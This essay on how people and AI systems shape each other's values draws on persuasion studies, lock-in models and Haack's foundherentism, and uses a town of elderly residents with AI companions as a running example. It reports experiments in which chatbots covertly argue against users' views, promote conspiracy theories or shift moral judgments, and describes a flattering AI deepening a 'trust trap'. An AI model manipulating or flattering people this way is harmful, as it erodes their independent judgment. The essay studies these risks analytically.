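# Lived experience as a check on values that humans and AI shape together

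## What is the circularity problem, and what would count as an outside input?

Human-AI value co-evolution is the process in which AI systems learn from human values while also changing them. Developers set up the learning on purpose, by training a language model on a huge body of human writing, which carries its authors' values, and then adjusting the model with people's judgments of its answers. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. A personal assistant may keep adapting after release, using the stored history of its conversations with one user.

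Much of the work on value alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act in line with human values, treats those values as a fixed target. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, object that values come from culture and significant life experiences, and that people's behavior reshapes their values in turn. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence) and argue that interaction with AI helps to form all of them.

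If some of what people value comes from their AI systems, and much of what the systems reproduce comes from people, then agreement between the two needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. Both may have recognized something good, or each may have shaped the other. How seriously to take the second possibility depends on how much AI influences people.

### How far AI moves people

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against laypeople, tournament winners, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues and stood to win £1,000. They also raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI held to human speed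 and message length, so much of the advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can deliver quickly.

AI persuasion appears to have less effect in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Since chatbots cannot force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion, the researchers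 conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks at the wider record and similarly concludes that studies repeatedly find strong effects, but no matching effects have appeared in the real world.

These results should lower estimates of how much a chatbot changes political opinion in passing, but they are less informative about values. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured a policy opinion, which in Kanwal and Tran's scheme is closer to practical goals than to identity or abstract values. The covert chatbot also depended on economic policy coming up, which may not happen often. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening, by contrast, is dealing with the value of company the whole time, whether or not either of them mentions it.

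The closest thing to a direct test on moral matters is a small study by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. It asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of scenarios, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then steered the conversation on some scenarios towards a stricter or a more lenient view, and chatted neutrally about others. Where it pushed for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the neutral scenarios barely changed, and participants found both chatbots about equally convincing. These results call for caution because the chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and extreme ratings tend to drift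 the same way by chance when people repeat them. The neutral scenarios started near the middle of the scale, so their average would hardly show that drift. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this explanation. Even so, a changed rating of a particular scenario is much less than a changed outlook on life, and the effect on how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers was weak and inconsistent.

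AI influence is therefore real, but it varies with the subject, how openly the AI argues and how often the matter comes up. Nobody has measured what years of daily use do to a person's deepest commitments, so the case for concern about values has to rest partly on the structure of the exchange.

### Why agreement can be circular

Agreement is good evidence when the parties reached it separately. Two witnesses who describe the same car are more convincing than one, unless they talked it over beforehand. The point has a simple form in probability. The observation that people and AI agree on a value supports that value only so far as agreement would have been less likely had the value been a bad one:

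P(agreement | the value is good) > P(agreement | the value is bad)

If mutual influence would have produced agreement in either case, the two probabilities are almost equal and the agreement is worth almost nothing.

AI can persuade people in either direction, at least on factual matters. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system instructed to argue for or against it. Their belief rose or fell substantially according to the instructions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose AI promoted the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than people whose AI debunked it, and came away trusting AI more, so their satisfaction did not show whether they had been told the truth. Later corrections undid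 the damage, and an instruction to give only accurate information greatly reduced the AI's power to mislead. A developer can write that instruction because someone can check whether factual claims are accurate. It is much harder to say what the equivalent would be for a claim about how people ought to live.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the loop mathematically. A group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy private observations and passes an overall belief to an AI, which pools the beliefs and broadcasts the result. Each person then treats the broadcast as independent evidence. Because it already includes their own belief, they count that belief twice. The AI learns from the inflated beliefs in the next round, and the process repeats.

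Whether this does lasting harm depends on trust. For an AI and N − 1 people, let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group locks on to a false answer when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the amount of confidence that returns to the AI after one round trip. When the AI expresses one unit of confidence, each of the other N − 1 people adopts a share λ₂ of it, and the AI then adopts a share λ₁ of what each person returns. If more than one unit returns, confidence keeps growing even without new evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows. Below the threshold, the group finds the truth. Above it, new private observations keep arriving, but their combined weight grows only in proportion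 to their number while the echoed confidence compounds, so early errors become permanent.

Qiu and colleagues' empirical evidence is less clear-cut than their theorem. In one simulation, a small language model played 100 people who began in two camps on a political question. After 200 rounds of consulting a shared AI authority, they had clustered closely around one view. However, language models may be easier to sway than the people they stand in for. In records of real conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found sustained drops in the diversity of what users wrote after new versions came out, but in some cases they found increases.

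Suppose a town gives its older residents AI companions. The residents talk to them daily, and the companions adapt to the kind of conversation each resident likes. The residents, in turn, come to think about company in terms they pick up from those conversations. After a year or two, residents and companions agree that this company is as good as human visits. They would probably have ended up agreeing even if they were wrong, so the town can't tell from their agreement whether they are right.

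Could the town at least tell from the agreement how far things had drifted? Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three researchers at Google DeepMind, give reason to doubt it. Their model tracks a user's values V, the AI's picture of those values M, and an environment E, which stands for the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people, the equations are:

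dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The AI pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength α, experience of the environment pulls the user with strength w, and the AI updates its picture at rate λ (a separate quantity from the trust weights above). If conditions change at a steady speed v, the gap between user and AI settles at v/λ, and the gap between user and environment settles at v(α + λ)/(λw). Only the second gap depends on α. With the researchers' default values of 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the gap between user and environment, from 40v to 120v. The gap between user and AI stays at 10v, so someone who monitored only that gap would not detect the change.

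Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more the better it matches them, so a well-matched pair carries on while both fall out of step with the world. A flattering AI makes the trap worse by hiding whatever mismatch remains. The researchers assume an environment that fixes which values serve people best, which a skeptic about values would question, and they disclaim any ethical prescription on this point. If lived experience is to correct values, something in it has to fix which values serve people best, as the environment, E, does in the equations.

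### Coherentism and the isolation objection

The same worry has an older form in epistemology. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord defends it for both moral and non-moral beliefs in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*. Its best-known application in ethics is reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made prominent in *A Theory of Justice*. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they fit. The equilibrium is narrow if it covers only moral judgments and principles, and wide if it also includes psychology, social science and anything else relevant.

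Critics reply with the isolation objection, which holds that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be cut off from the world, like the events in a well-plotted novel. Sayre-McCord himself sets out the version for ethics, in which a method that starts from whatever someone happens to believe and tidies it up yields principles that no one has reason to take an interest in. He answers that approaching a wide equilibrium amounts to fitting one's beliefs to the available evidence, so the resulting beliefs are better justified. He also concedes that coherence alone is no reason to think a set of views true.

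His reply depends heavily on the width of the equilibrium, and co-evolution threatens that width. A resident of the town who wanted to think the question through would consult other people, read about loneliness and look for principles that make sense of what they learn. If the neighbors have been talking to the same companions, and a companion summarizes the research and helps word the principles, little of the material the resident gathers will be independent.

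A coherentist can take experience into account, because "I feel lonely on Sundays" is a belief that has to fit with the resident's other beliefs. But the resident can restore the fit either by doubting the companion's value or by explaining the loneliness away, and coherence alone does not obviously favor the first. Susan Haack's foundherentism, which holds that justification needs both experience and mutual support among beliefs, is one attempt to give the feeling independent weight.

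### Three candidates and a test

The town lacks outside input, meaning information whose content is not settled by the values under test or by the AI whose influence is in question. Lived experience offers three candidates. The most immediate is felt suffering and flourishing, such as a resident's loneliness or contentment over months of living this way. The second is practical failure, where an arrangement does not do what its supporters expected. For example, a resident might stop eating properly without anyone noticing, because visitors used to notice such things without anyone having planned it. John Dewey based an account of value judgments on results of this kind. The third is the testimony of affected people, meaning those who bear the consequences of a practice whether or not they have a say in it. In the town, they include the residents and the daughter who now calls less often.

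Being part of someone's life does not make a piece of information outside input. It has to meet three conditions.

**An outside input must be able to contradict the values held.** If the town asks residents only which of the companion's voices they like best, no answer can count against the scheme. A resident's low mood can't count against it either if everyone has agreed in advance to treat that mood as a sign that the resident needs more time with the companion.

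**Its content must depend at least partly on something the AI does not control.** The degree varies. A resident's weight depends mostly on food and health, while their answer to a survey depends on both their life and the survey's wording. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people what they prefer helps to create the preference. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. The companion has more control over a survey it words and conducts than over one conducted by a stranger. Circumstances can also come under the AI's influence. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to let institutions follow the population's values, so the environment that was supposed to correct people begins to follow them. If the town cancels its visiting service because residents say they do not miss it, the companion may actually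 become the best company available.

**An outside input must reach the people who revise the values and carry some weight with them.** In Qiu and colleagues' model, people keep making honest, independent observations, but above the threshold those observations change nothing because the echo outweighs them. In the town, the people who might revise the shared judgment are the residents, the council that pays for the scheme and the developers who retrain the companions. If a daughter's worry reaches none of them, it can't correct that judgment, even if it is well founded.

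An input that meets all three conditions can still be wrong. A resident may be miserable because of a bereavement unrelated to the companion, and a visitor who has lost a job may give a slanted account of what the residents have lost. Meeting the conditions qualifies an input as evidence against a shared value, but that evidence may be weak or strong. An input that qualifies today may also stop qualifying later, since an AI may come to shape the feelings and reports that people were relying on to check it.

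## How can experience support beliefs that also support one another?

Susan Haack presented foundherentism in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) as a theory of empirical justification, that is, of what gives a person good grounds for a belief about how the world is. It is a separate question whether experience can count in the same way for or against a claim about what is good. But the town's judgment of its companions rests partly on the factual belief that they have made the residents less lonely, and foundherentism applies directly to that belief.

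### Why Haack rejects both older theories

If asked why it believes this, the council might answer that residents talk to their companions for hours. To explain why long conversations are a sign of less loneliness, it needs another belief, and that one needs support too. Foundationalism is the traditional way to end this regress. Tramel (2007), in *Haack's foundherentism is a foundationalism*, quotes Haack's definition of it, on which some justified beliefs are basic, meaning they are justified independently of any other belief, and all the rest get their justification from basic ones, so support runs in only one direction.

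Haack objects in Partisan Review (1995) that no class of beliefs can both rest on experience alone and support all the others. A resident's belief that he has a heavy feeling right now may rest on experience alone, but it implies hardly anything about the companions. His belief that he is lonelier than he was last year would support much more, but it depends on his memory and on what he takes loneliness to be.

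Foundationalists can soften their theory by granting that experience only partly justifies basic beliefs and that derived beliefs also support one another. Haack thinks these concessions undo the theory. If a basic belief is only partly justified, other beliefs could make it more or less justified, and if derived beliefs can support each other, it is hard to see why they can't also support basic ones. Haack (1997) points out in *Reply to BonJour* that nobody could believe only that there is a dog in the room, with no beliefs about dogs, their own location, or their ability to recognize a familiar animal three yards away.

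Coherentism handles that interdependence well. Haack objects that it makes justification a relation among beliefs only, which leaves out experience. Laurence BonJour, whom she was answering, had tried to fix this with an "Observation Requirement", under which a justified set of beliefs must include some that arise spontaneously, without inference, along with the belief that such beliefs are reliable. Haack found the requirement ambiguous. It may mean only that people must believe that some of their beliefs come from experience, which they could do without any contact with the world. Or it may mean that some of their beliefs really must come from experience, but then justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs, and the theory is not coherentist. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) accepts that coherentism fails for this reason.

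Foundherentism therefore lets beliefs support one another in any direction, but neither that support nor experience is ever sufficient alone.

### How an experience becomes evidence

Karl Popper argued that experience can't justify anything, because logical relations hold only between statements, and seeing something is an event, not a statement. Haack (2001), in *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence*, accepts his point about logic but rejects his conclusion, because it would mean that seeing a black swan has no bearing on whether all swans are white. She infers that justification involves more than logic.

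Haack's own account separates two things people call evidence. A person's S-evidence for a belief (S for "state") consists of the mental states that help to cause or sustain it, including perceptions, feelings, memories and other beliefs. The C-evidence (C for "content") consists of statements that someone can weigh. For a belief, the matching statement is what the person believes. For an experience, it is that the person is having that experience, described by what would normally produce it. One of her examples is the perceptual state a person would normally be in when looking at a rabbit three feet away in good light.

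Suppose a daughter visits her father, finds him sitting in a dim room with his dinner untouched, and comes to believe that he is lonely. Seeing him helps cause the belief. The evidence to weigh is the statement that she is in the state of someone who sees, in poor light, a man alone with an untouched dinner. That statement has to be true, because an experience she never had could not have caused her belief. She doesn't have to put it into words or even believe it.

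The causal half of the theory matters because people can have good evidence for a belief and still hold it for some other reason. Haack calls a belief warranted for a person if their evidence supports it, and justified only if they hold it because of that evidence. Months of pleasant evenings may support a resident's belief that he is content, even if he holds it only because his companion keeps telling him so. His belief is then warranted but not justified, and he might well have held it even if the evenings had been miserable.

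Haack argues that an experience supports one statement and not another because people learn words in the presence of the things the words describe. Most people first hear "this is a glass of water" when a glass of water is in view, so seeing one partly supports the claim that one is there. The support is only partial because they later learn what else has to be true of water, such as how it behaves in chemical tests.

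### Three measures and a small crossword

Haack uses a crossword puzzle to model how experience and other beliefs work together. The clues represent experience, and the entries already filled in represent a person's other beliefs. Only the entries need justification.

Take a grid of three rows and three columns in which every row and every column must be a word. Two people fill it in without looking at the clues:

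```
First filling        Second filling

   C A T                B I T
   A G E                E R A
   R O E                D E N
```

Both are perfectly coherent. Each contains six English words, and every letter works in two of them at once. Someone with nothing but the grid would have no reason to prefer either. The clues change that:

| Entry | Clue | First filling | Second filling |
|---|---|---|---|
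| 1 across | Small piece | CAT | BIT |
| 4 across | Long period | AGE | ERA |
| 5 across | Lion's home | ROE | DEN |
| 1 down | Piece of furniture | CAR | BED |
| 2 down | Anger | AGO | IRE |
| 3 down | Light brown | TEE | TAN |

Only the second filling fits all the clues. With different clues ("household pet", "fish eggs" and so on), the first would have been right, even though the grid would be the same. Both AGE and ERA fit the clue for 4 across. A solver who read only that clue could write in AGE, build the first filling around it, and end up with a coherent grid that fits the clue but has the wrong letter in eight of the nine squares.

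Haack judges how justified a belief is in three ways, each with a counterpart in the puzzle. One is how well the evidence supports the belief. In the puzzle, ERA fits its clue, and its letters fit BED, IRE and TAN. For beliefs, Haack thinks support depends on how well the belief and the evidence fit together in an explanation, and it comes in degrees. A higher rate of lung cancer among smokers supports the claim that smoking causes the disease, and the discovery of specific genetic damage that smoking causes supports it much more.

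How well a belief is justified also depends on how secure the reasons for it are, independently of that belief. BED supports ERA only to the extent that the solver has grounds for BED that don't include ERA, such as BED's own clue and its fit with BIT and DEN. If the solver wrote in BED just because it shares an E with ERA, BED adds no support for ERA. This is how Haack keeps mutual support from becoming a vicious circle. A solver who traces the reasons back eventually reaches clues, which need no further support.

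The remaining measure is comprehensiveness, or how much of the relevant evidence is included. The solver who stopped after "long period" had found nothing against AGE only because they had looked at so little. Further evidence can count against a belief, as reading "anger" would have immediately counted against the first filling.

Haack does not combine the measures into a single score, so there may be no answer to which of two beliefs is better justified overall. She also denies that degrees of warrant are probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one, but both may lack warrant when there is too little evidence. Before anyone had asked the residents about their evenings, the town had no warrant for believing either that the companions had helped or that they hadn't.

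As she acknowledges, the analogy has limits. Nobody designed the world as a puzzle, we have no published solution to check our answers against, and several beliefs may depend on a single clue.

### The town as a crossword

After the companions' first year, residents talk to them for hours, have stopped mentioning their old visitors, and hear from their children less. One explanation is that the companions have relieved the residents' loneliness, so that residents enjoy the conversations, no longer miss their visitors, and sound so cheerful on the telephone that their children call less. Another is that the residents are as lonely as ever, because they have nobody else to talk to, have given up on their visitors, and have children who call less because they assume that someone is looking after them.

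The beliefs in each account fit together equally well, like crossing entries in a crossword. The hours of conversation fit both accounts, just as the clue "long period" fits both answers. The town needs experiences that would differ depending on which account is true, such as how a resident feels after the conversation ends, or what the daughter sees when she arrives unannounced.

The resident's feeling at the end of the evening is a clue. "I am lonely" is easy to mistake for a clue, but it is an entry, because it states what he makes of the feeling. When a council officer reads that sentence in a survey, the officer's only clue is that the resident wrote it. To work out whether he is lonely, the officer has to use other beliefs, including beliefs about how honestly people answer surveys.

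The measure of independent security can reveal a mistake that the council could easily make. Suppose the companions send the council weekly mood reports. The council trusts the reports because they show that the residents are content, as it expected, and it uses the reports as evidence for that same belief. Without that belief, the council has no reason to trust the reports, so they can't add any support to it.

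### Is it a modest foundationalism?

BonJour doubts that Haack has found a third position. Many foundationalists already hold that experience gives basic beliefs a little justification, which coherence then raises to the level that knowledge requires. Haack agrees with them that mutual support alone justifies nothing, so it seems that any support other beliefs offer must have come originally from basic beliefs.

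Haack calls this view "feeble foundationalism" and replies that it makes no sense. Its defenders would have to ignore a person's other beliefs when first assessing a basic belief's justification, then count them afterwards. They also couldn't define basic beliefs as those that get some support directly from experience, since almost any belief might qualify. For instance, a physicist may draw a conclusion about the composition of electrons from what she sees in a bubble chamber.

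Tramel takes BonJour's side. He argues that a theory is foundationalist if it traces all support back to justification that some beliefs have independently of other beliefs. Haack's theory does so, because she treats experience as a person's ultimate evidence and never allows a belief to support an experience. If every belief gets some support directly from experience, then every belief is basic, and the category of derived beliefs is merely empty. He compares it to a clause in a will that provides for secondary beneficiaries who have all died. In a 2016 reply to critics, Haack likens this sort of argument to the tricks of a barrack-room lawyer, though she wonders whether she should have prevented it by stating in her definition of foundationalism that derived beliefs never support basic ones.

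If stopping the regress defines foundationalism, Tramel is probably right about the label. That does little to weaken the account of evidence, and it helps explain when coherence supports a belief. ERA and TAN share the letter A, but the match raises confidence only if the solver reached each word separately, from its own clue. The same is true of two witnesses who describe the same car, whose agreement raises confidence only if they reached their accounts separately.

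### How can a feeling or a glimpse justify anything?

BonJour's deeper criticism is to ask how an experience can justify a belief if it is only a cause, with no content that can bear logically on the belief. He also asks why the experience yields the particular statement that Haack assigns to it, and thinks she settles the matter by stipulation. When he looks out at a room full of people, he is aware of patterns of color and shape. His belief that this is how a room full of people looks is based on those patterns, so it can't be where justification starts.

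Haack replies that she is making explicit the standards people already use. If someone asked why she thinks there is a woodpecker in the tree, she would say that she can see it, that it is daylight and that the tree is only ten feet away. Or she might admit that the bird is against the light. Such answers combine how things look with what is there and how good the conditions are for seeing it. She adds that BonJour has misread her, because the statement about a person's experience has to be true, but the person doesn't have to believe it.

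She also shows that the standards can be demanding. Suppose a man looks at a day-old female chick and believes it is female. His experience gives this belief little support, even if we describe it as the kind a normal observer has when looking at a female chick, because normal observers can't tell the sex of a day-old chick.

Ryan, in *The Foundherentist View of Justification by Experience*, defends Haack with the more specific proposal that experience helps to justify a belief by making true certain other beliefs on whose truth the justification depends. *What does Haack's double-aspect experientialism give us?* argues that the causal half of the theory has a problem too, because it mishandles deviant causal chains, in which one thing causes another by the wrong route. The daughter might be so upset by seeing her father in the dim room that she believes the next thing she reads, a leaflet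 claiming that all old people are lonely. What she saw caused her belief, but she never treated it as evidence.

Haack describes well how people weigh what they see. She does not show that weighing it this way leads to the truth, and she concedes that her standards would fail if a demon were deceiving everyone. BonJour's question therefore remains partly open, but it applies to all empirical knowledge and gives the town no special reason for doubt. A narrower but more troubling problem is that Haack's best examples involve a normal observer in normal conditions. The daughter can turn on the light or ask a neighbor to look, but only her father can observe his loneliness from the inside.

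In *Susan Haack's Foundherentist Theory of Empirical Justification*, a set of University of Colorado teaching notes, Michael Tooley argues that a belief about one's own present sensations can be justified without support from any other belief, whereas every word in a crossword crosses at least one other. He finds it unclear whether Haack can allow for such isolated beliefs. She could perhaps treat them as entries with a clue and no crossings, though this would weaken the analogy. This concession would matter little for the town, because a belief that needs no others ("I feel like this now") does not yet distinguish loneliness from tiredness, and so can't count for or against the companions.

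Another of Tooley's objections is more worrying. Suppose a man has good evidence that a certain brain state always accompanies a certain experience, and good evidence that he is in that brain state. He infers that he is having the experience, but the correlation is not quite perfect and he is not having it. On Haack's account he could still be justified, because his lack of the experience played no part in causing his belief and so is not among his evidence. Tooley regards this as a defect that a better theory would avoid. In the town, a resident whose companion has judged his mood correctly for months could easily make a similar mistake, accepting its judgment that he is content on an evening when he is not. Haack's measure of comprehensiveness partly answers the objection, since his evidence omits something highly relevant when it omits how he actually feels. But the omission would only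 lower his degree of justification, and he might not notice it.

Tooley also asks how much experience a set of beliefs needs, and whether a clue for only one entry in a huge crossword would justify the rest. Haack gives no number, and the small grid suggests that looking for one would be a mistake. The clue "long period" fits both fillings, while "anger" rules out the first by itself. A few experiences that would differ between rival accounts would help the town more than a thousand hours of logged conversation that would be the same under each.

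### Reasonable beliefs that lack warrant

Haack extends the model to groups that hold beliefs, such as councils and towns. If several people are working on one crossword, and some think 4 across is "intent" while others think it is "intern", the group can rely only on its being one or the other. The members also need good reason to trust each other's reports, and they need to share their evidence, because evidence that one member keeps private does little for the rest. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in a journal, but they went unread for decades, and during that time his theory had far more warrant for him than for anyone else.

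A problem arises when the evidence against a shared belief is split between two people. Suppose the daughter knows that her father talks to his companion longest on the days when he feels worst, and a technician knows that the companion's mood score rises with the length of the conversation. Together, these facts mean that the score can't serve as evidence of contentment. Each fact alone seems too trivial to mention, so neither person is unreasonable in leaving it out. The people in the town trust one another and otherwise share what they know, and what they share supports the belief that the residents are content. The belief therefore appears to satisfy Haack's conditions for group warrant, even though the town as a whole has the evidence that undermines it. Requiring everyone to share everything would solve the problem, but no group could follow that rule.

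An individual can be in a similar position. If a resident reads that a study found companions helpful, then on Haack's account his warrant for believing it depends on what he has read and how well it fits with his other beliefs. But whether he can know the claim is true also seems to depend on whether the researchers made the observations they reported.

For these reasons the crossword is a better model of rationality than of warrant, in the strong sense of whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. A belief is rational if a responsible person would hold it on the evidence that has reached them. Haack could answer that failing to pass on relevant facts is poor communication, which lowers the group's warrant somewhat. She also distinguishes the objective quality of evidence from what is reasonable from a person's own point of view. But nobody in the town could tell that its warrant had fallen.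 If the grid is well filled, the council is entitled to believe that the companions help and to act on that belief, so long as it keeps looking for people who know something it does not.

### How background beliefs affect the reading of clues

Clues need no justification, but people have to interpret them using what they already believe. When James Watson saw Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photograph of DNA, he was at once convinced that the molecule was a helix. Someone who knew the word "helix" only from telephone cords would have learned little from the same image. Background beliefs also affect what people count as evidence. Haack (1995) imagines two members of an appointments committee, one of whom wants to reject a candidate because of his handwriting, while the other thinks handwriting reveals nothing about character.

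The most serious weakness in using experience to correct values that people and AI have shaped together is that the AI may also shape how people interpret their experience. Whether a resident takes a low mood as evidence against an AI companion or as a sign that he needs more time with it depends on beliefs he may have picked up from the companion. If the AI influences both his other beliefs and how he interprets his experience, he may seem to have no independent check on either.

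Beliefs have a limited influence on experience. Wilson (2020) combines Haack's theory with the account of perception that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave in 1903. Peirce held that a perceptual judgment comes from both a sensory stimulus and the habits of belief through which a person interprets it. Wilson argues that such judgments can still test hypotheses, because the senses sustain the judgments directly, whereas a hypothesis has a much weaker link to experience. Peirce also held that people can control whether they look but not what they judge when they do. Someone who judges a white surface to be clean can look more closely and find that it is dirty. In the same way, a resident who expects to enjoy an evening can still be bored by it.

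Observations by other people also help, because they can separate one person's peculiarities from what any normal observer would perceive. Haack describes a dispute over whether an extremely diluted solution of bee venom affects blood cells, in which one person had apparently made all the observations that supported an effect. Nobody else can feel the resident's loneliness, but his daughter can see the untouched dinner, and her background beliefs don't come from his companion. Her view is a weaker check if those beliefs come from a companion of her own.

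The beliefs that guide the reading can themselves be tested. Whether handwriting reveals character doesn't depend on what the committee thinks, and someone could find out by comparing candidates' handwriting with how they later behave. The resident's belief that low moods come from too little time with the companion can likewise be checked against separate evidence, including how he feels after evenings when he has talked to the companion for longer.

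Haack does not think that probabilities capture warrant, but they can illustrate how a biased reading still provides evidence. Suppose the companion has taught a resident to make light of low moods, so that he says he is fine on 95 percent of the days when he is content and on 80 percent of the days when he is lonely. "Fine" is then very weak evidence of contentment, because he is only about 1.2 times as likely to say it on a content day as on a lonely one. But he is four times as likely to say that he is not fine on a lonely day as on a content one (20 percent against 5), so a complaint, which goes against what he has learned, is still substantial evidence of loneliness. His answers would carry no information about whether he was lonely only if he said he was fine equally often on both kinds of day.

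## Can experience be evidence about what is good or right?

A resident's low mood on Sundays can count against the belief that his companion has made him less lonely. It is harder to say whether it can count against the belief that he is living well, or that the town would be right to cancel its visiting service. Those are beliefs about value, and extending Haack's theory to them requires finding something that can serve as the clues.

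### Harman's challenge

Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, gives a well-known reason to doubt that anything can be evidence about what is good or right. He compares two people. A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." A passer-by sees children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that what they are doing is wrong.

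Harman agrees that both the physicist and the passer-by have observed something. Since what people observe depends partly on what they already believe, a person with moral views can see that the act is wrong. The two cases differ in what explains the thought. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well, it would not be evidence of a proton. The best explanation of the passer-by's thought includes the children, the gasoline and the passer-by's moral sensibility, and adding that the act really is wrong doesn't seem to improve that explanation.

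Even Sayre-McCord, who thinks that some moral beliefs are justified, admits that people seem able to explain all their moral views without supposing that any of them are true. This is more troubling when humans and AI shape values together. If two years of conversation with an AI companion have helped form a resident's moral sensibility, the companion's influence may explain his moral reactions. He might then have had the same reactions whether or not they were correct.

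According to Peped's *Summary*, Nicholas Sturgeon replies that physics is in the same position. If ordinary moral beliefs are roughly right, the passer-by would not have thought the act wrong if it had not been wrong, because children who were doing nothing wrong would not have been burning a cat. If those beliefs are wildly mistaken, the passer-by would still have thought it wrong, but a physicist with wildly mistaken theories would also go on "observing" protons that were not there.

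This is a fair answer to someone who doubts all of morality. It helps the town less, because it assumes that the background beliefs are roughly right, and the town wants to know whether its beliefs about company have gone wrong. Just as a physicist who doubts a theory can look for an observation that does not depend on it, the town needs evidence that does not depend on those beliefs.

### Moral intuitions as clues

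The simplest way to extend Haack's theory is to put moral intuitions in the place of experience, as Cain (2013) does in *Moral Foundherentism*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Southern Mississippi. For Cain, a moral claim is intuitive when it feels true or "makes sense" to someone, and an intuition is neither a belief nor an emotion. Cain holds that a person's moral beliefs have no justification unless at least some of them rest on intuitions, and that they become more justified the better they fit with the person's other beliefs, moral and non-moral.

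Cain's version of the isolation objection is that coherence can't rule out a consistent egoist, who thinks everyone should promote only their own interests. He also imagines two people with identical beliefs, including the belief that their moral views rest on intuition. Only one actually has the intuitions, and Cain thinks that person's moral beliefs are obviously better justified.

Cain concedes that a belief can seem intuitive when it really comes from habit, brainwashing or conformity. This is a bigger problem than he allows. If a belief counts as an intuition because it feels true, then a view picked up from a companion can count too, since it may feel as true as any other. If the origin matters, Cain has to say which origins are good. He deliberately leaves this open, and counts that as an advantage because his theory then fits many accounts of what moral facts are. On one such account,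 the intuition that charity is good comes from the features that make it good, such as its benefits to people in need. On another, morality depends on the mind, which would explain why intuitions match it. The second account would be a problem for the town, unless morality depends on a part of the mind that conversation can't change.

In Haack's theory, experiences are valuable as clues because of how they normally come about. An intuition of unknown origin is like a clue that someone may have written after looking at the completed grid. The chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues suggests that AI can produce such intuitions, since participants presumably regarded their changed moral judgments as their own.

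Some intuitions deserve more trust than others. A resident might have held one since long before the companions arrived, or might keep it even though his companion constantly encourages the opposite. But telling good intuitions from bad ones requires knowing what caused them and whether such causes are reliable, and another intuition can't provide that knowledge.

### How people learn what is good for them

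In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) tries to show that ordinary, non-moral experience can support beliefs about value. He begins with two reasons for believing in a physical world. The world has features that do not depend on what anyone thinks, which he calls independence, and it affects people in ways that shape their thoughts, which he calls feedback. For example, a plan can fail however confident the planner is, and the failure can change the planner's mind. Railton argues that facts about what is good for a person meet both conditions.

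People often want things out of ignorance, so Peter Railton can't simply equate a person's good with what the person wants. He imagines a version of the actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances, and who reasons perfectly. He calls this version A+. A's good is roughly what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place.

A+ recommends something because of facts about A's constitution and situation, and Railton calls those facts A's objective interests. A+ therefore does not decide what is good for A. Railton compares A+ to an ideally informed physicist who gives a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of radioactive decay because the chance really is one in five.

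Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear liquids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Tad, another traveler in the same condition, does want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up. Both men acted on what they wanted, and believing that milk was good for him would not have made Lonnie feel any better. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants matched his interests more closely than Lonnie's did.

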